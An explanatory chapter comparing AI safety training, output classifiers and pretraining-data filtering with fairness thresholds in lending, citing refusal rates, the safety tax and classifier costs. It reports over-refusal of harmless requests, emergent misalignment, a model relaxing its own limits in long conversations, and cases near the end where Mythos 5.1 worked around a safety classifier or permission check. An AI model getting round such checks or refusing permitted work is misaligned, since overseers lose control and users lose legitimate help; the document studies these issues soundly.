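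In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each request, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model as the grader. This grader separately scores whether the model's reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful.

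Neither method states the constraint as an equation. A lender can set the slack to 5 points, but a language model developer has to test the finished model to find out how strict it has become and what else has changed.

### Losses in reasoning

Safety training can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Sun and colleagues define this "safety tax" as the drop in the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, or zero if the score does not drop. Such losses predate reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of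 a model, but some loss remained.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of fine-tuning a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples. Training took about 10 minutes with short refusals and 15 with long ones. Reasoning accuracy is the average over three tests in mathematics and science, and the last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

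| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long, reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short, fixed refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the short refusals left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The model may have learned to think briefly about everything because every example showed the same brief thought followed by a refusal.

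The two kinds of safety data are hard to compare because models trained on them still gave harmful answers at different rates, just as fairness methods are hard to compare when they leave different gaps between groups. Training on the long refusals reduced reasoning ability less, but it was also much less effective at preventing harmful answers. In another reasoning model, LIMO32B, it lowered accuracy on a graduate-level science test by 8 points without reducing harmful answers at all.

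Training a third model, from DeepSeek, on the long refusals lowered its score on the same test by only 1 point. A larger DeepSeek model had written those refusals, so Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data do less damage when they resemble the model's own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by having a model restate each safety example in its own words before being trained on it. Before safety training, the model had a reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

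| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy: original data, rewritten data | Safe responses: original data, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (short refusals) | 18.5%, 48.7% | 99.5%, 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7%, 44.1% | 98.4%, 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1%, 42.3% | 98.4%, 98.4% |

This comparison is fairer because safety is nearly equal within each row. Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy with the short refusals, but only a fifth with STAR-1, and the model remained 9 to 16 points below its original accuracy. Xie and colleagues also found that 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so much of the accuracy loss may come from training for longer than refusals require.

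Sun and colleagues instead correct the training steps. Let s be the gradient of the safety loss and r the gradient of the reasoning loss. If their inner product s·r is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse, so the method replaces s with

s − (s·r / |r|²) · r

which removes the part that does the damage. For example, suppose a model had only two weights, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.5, 1). The corrected gradient is (0, 1). A small step using it leaves the reasoning loss unchanged and makes 80% as much progress on safety. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell used a similar projection to keep improvements in accuracy from helping their adversary.

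Sun and colleagues report no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The correction is exact only for very small steps, and it protects only the kinds of reasoning the developer includes in the training data. Even so, the result suggests the large losses in the earlier experiments came mostly from training on safety examples alone.

### Overconfident scores

Fine-tuning can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the pretrained model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was much worse after fine-tuning.

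In *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked language models about people in US census data, such as whether someone's income was high, and used the probability the model assigned to each answer as a score. They compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Both kinds were poorly calibrated on the income task when the questions were multiple-choice. The base models were underconfident, with scores too close to 50%, and the tuned models were overconfident, with scores too close to 0% and 100%. For the largest Llama and Mistral models, tuning worsened calibration without improving predictive performance.

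The result depends on how the user asks. When the researchers asked for the probability as a number, the base models were more overconfident than the tuned models, which were about neutral on average. Instruction tuning also covers much more than safety, so these results do not show how safety training alone affects calibration.

As with scores from constrained training, recalibration can correct overconfident scores only if they still rank people correctly.

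### Narrow training with broad effects

When a lender moves a threshold, the decision changes only for applicants with scores between the old and new thresholds, whereas fine-tuning a language model changes weights that the model uses for everything. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated requests. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

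In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activations toward honesty while it was running, without retraining it, lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varied between questions and that the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment.

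These experiments show that a developer cannot assume that training a model on one behavior will leave its other behaviors unchanged. However, all of them used bad examples, so they do not show that training a model to refuse makes it misaligned.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports how several models did on both kinds of error, failing to refuse harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Anthropic ran the tests across 16 policy areas in seven languages, without its output classifiers. Each pair of figures is for the model alone and with the system prompt, the instructions Anthropic adds to every conversation in its chat product.

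| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests: alone, with system prompt | Refusals of harmless requests: alone, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7%, 99.5% | 0%, 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3%, 98.5% | 0.09%, 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.9%, 99.5% | 0.01%, 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7%, 99.2% | 0.59%, 1.54% |

For each model, the system prompt made responses safer but also increased refusals of harmless requests. Developers can therefore shift the balance without retraining. Better models can also improve on both measures. Fable 5 gave more safe responses than Sonnet 5 and refused fewer harmless requests, with and without the system prompt. The tradeoff still appears in some areas. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

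Changing what training rewards can reduce these refusals. Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline, which works badly for dual-use questions, where the same information can serve harmless or harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that scores the model's response instead. It penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as a safer alternative. The model can then give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

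In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, models trained this way were safer on dual-use requests and substantially more helpful, and their remaining failures were less severe. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence because GPT-5 differs from it in other ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that moves beyond bare refusals. Its own method still refuses but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

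A model that helps with only part of a harmful request can still reveal too much. On its own, Fable 5.1 responded safely to harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mostly because of its answers to questions about illegal substances. It tended to decline the explicit request but then give related practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

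### How an output classifier works

An output classifier leaves the main model unchanged. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds one:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and responses of both kinds.
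3. Add variety by translating and paraphrasing them, and add a large collection of harmless text.
4. Fine-tune a model on these examples to predict, after each token, whether the complete response will be harmful.
5. Set a threshold, and stop the response as soon as the score exceeds it.

The system also includes a classifier that checks the user's request. The output classifier has to score unfinished text because users see the response as the model writes it. If the scores after each of four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the response stops at the third token, even though the fourth score is low. Training therefore gradually shifts from evaluating each score separately to evaluating the highest score so far.

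Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds much as a lender picks a point on a ROC curve. They set limits on refusals of harmless requests, one of which allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point in ordinary multi-turn conversations. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts to extract forbidden information.

### What output classifiers cost

The first prototype was too strict for public use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The researchers measured refusals on 5,000 conversations, so the increase is only about 19 conversations and is uncertain. A version that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

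In return, the chemical-weapons version blocked 95% of deliberate attempts to extract forbidden information, compared with 14% for safety training alone. The researchers had designed these attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Safety training is still useful against plainly harmful requests, and the trained models in the table above responded safely to about 95% of them.

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduced compute by using a small classifier to decide which exchanges a large one should check. In the first design tested, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. If the small one uses 1 unit per exchange and sends a tenth of exchanges to the large one, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for using the large one on everything. The small classifier can raise many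 false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads only to a second check.

They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a logistic regression on activations that the main model already computes as it generates text. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the complete system refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use and would increase computation by about 1%.

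These figures apply to classifiers with a narrow target. The drawbacks grow when a company wants to block a whole field. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. If they flagged a request, Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

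The average loss in quality is the share of requests that fall back to the weaker model, multiplied by the difference in quality between the two models. If 5% of requests fall back and the weaker model succeeds 20 percentage points less often, the average success rate drops by 1 point. But for a biologist whose requests all fall back, it drops by 20 points. As with fairness constraints, developers should report the loss for each group of users as well as the average.

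The filters can also affect work outside their intended field. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has more permissive filters. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cybersecurity filter caused this gap even though the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. Newer filters may interfere less. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that the classifiers' trigger rate on another test, FrontierBench, fell from 42% to 5%.

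### Where the parallel with fairness holds

A filter, like a threshold, leaves the predictor unchanged. Anthropic can therefore offer one set of weights to everyone as Fable 5.1 and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1. This resembles setting a separate threshold for each group, except that people qualify by what they do rather than by a characteristic such as race or sex. This approach also follows Rambachan and colleagues' advice to keep preferences out of the predictor. A developer who relied on training alone would need a second version of the model for vetted users.

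Developers can also correct a filter after release. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Raising the threshold would have been quicker but would have let more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally catches those requests, though it continues to block some legitimate research in virology, toxicology and drug development.

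It is also easier to measure how much a filter reduces a model's performance than to measure the same effect for safety training. A developer can run the same model with and without the filter, as in the comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This avoids the problem of unequal base models that Cruz and Hardt found in studies of fairness. For safety training, the developer needs a version of the model that has had all the same training except the safety part.

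### Where the parallel breaks

If a lender's predictor gives each applicant a Bayes-optimal score, the lender only needs to set thresholds on that score. A language model's token probabilities indicate how likely a sentence is, not how harmful it is, so the developer has to train a classifier to score harm, and that classifier makes its own errors. Hardt and colleagues' theorem therefore does not apply, and a filter that uses the classifier could be poor even if the language model were perfect.

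Blocking a language model's response is also often a poor substitute for a good response, whereas refusing a loan is one of the two decisions a lender wants to make. Safe-completion trains the main model to write a better response, which a classifier that only filters outputs can't do.

False positives are a bigger problem for agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions, such as running programs and sending messages. If a task takes 200 steps and the filter's errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.38% per step gives a 53% chance of at least one wrong block, and a rate of 0.05% gives a 9.5% chance. More steps also give the filter more chances to catch a harmful task, but the agent may do something irreversible before the filter catches it.

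Safety training is also less reliable in longer conversations. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single-message requests about suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations about the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of them without the system prompt and 94% with it. The two tests use different grading, and the estimates for conversations are imprecise, but Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

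Unlike a credit score, an agent's behavior can change because someone checks it. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a faulty permission check to finish a user's task. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for, so the developer may lose an independent check on the model.

### Released weights and filtered training data

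Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer's output classifiers do not come with the weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter. The downloaded model keeps its safety training, but further training can weaken it, even unintentionally. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training alone more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

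A developer who publishes a model's weights can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, a form of pre-processing, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with material on biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to restore the missing knowledge, and in all but one of the tests they resisted attacks better than models with other safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text weakened two safeguards that developers add by training a finished model, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. Combining data filtering with those safeguards gave stronger protection than either alone.

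Filtering the data has the disadvantage of being much harder to reverse than filtering outputs. No later adjustment of the model's outputs can restore what it never learned, as with Woodworth and colleagues' score that had dropped the feature X. The developer intends this for would-be attackers, but vaccine researchers lose the same knowledge. The developer also has to decide before pretraining what to remove, and correcting a mistake may require repeating it. Data filtering is best suited to specialized knowledge that appears in identifiable documents. It is less useful against misuse of general skills such as programming, which a model can learn from harmless text and which most users want it to have.
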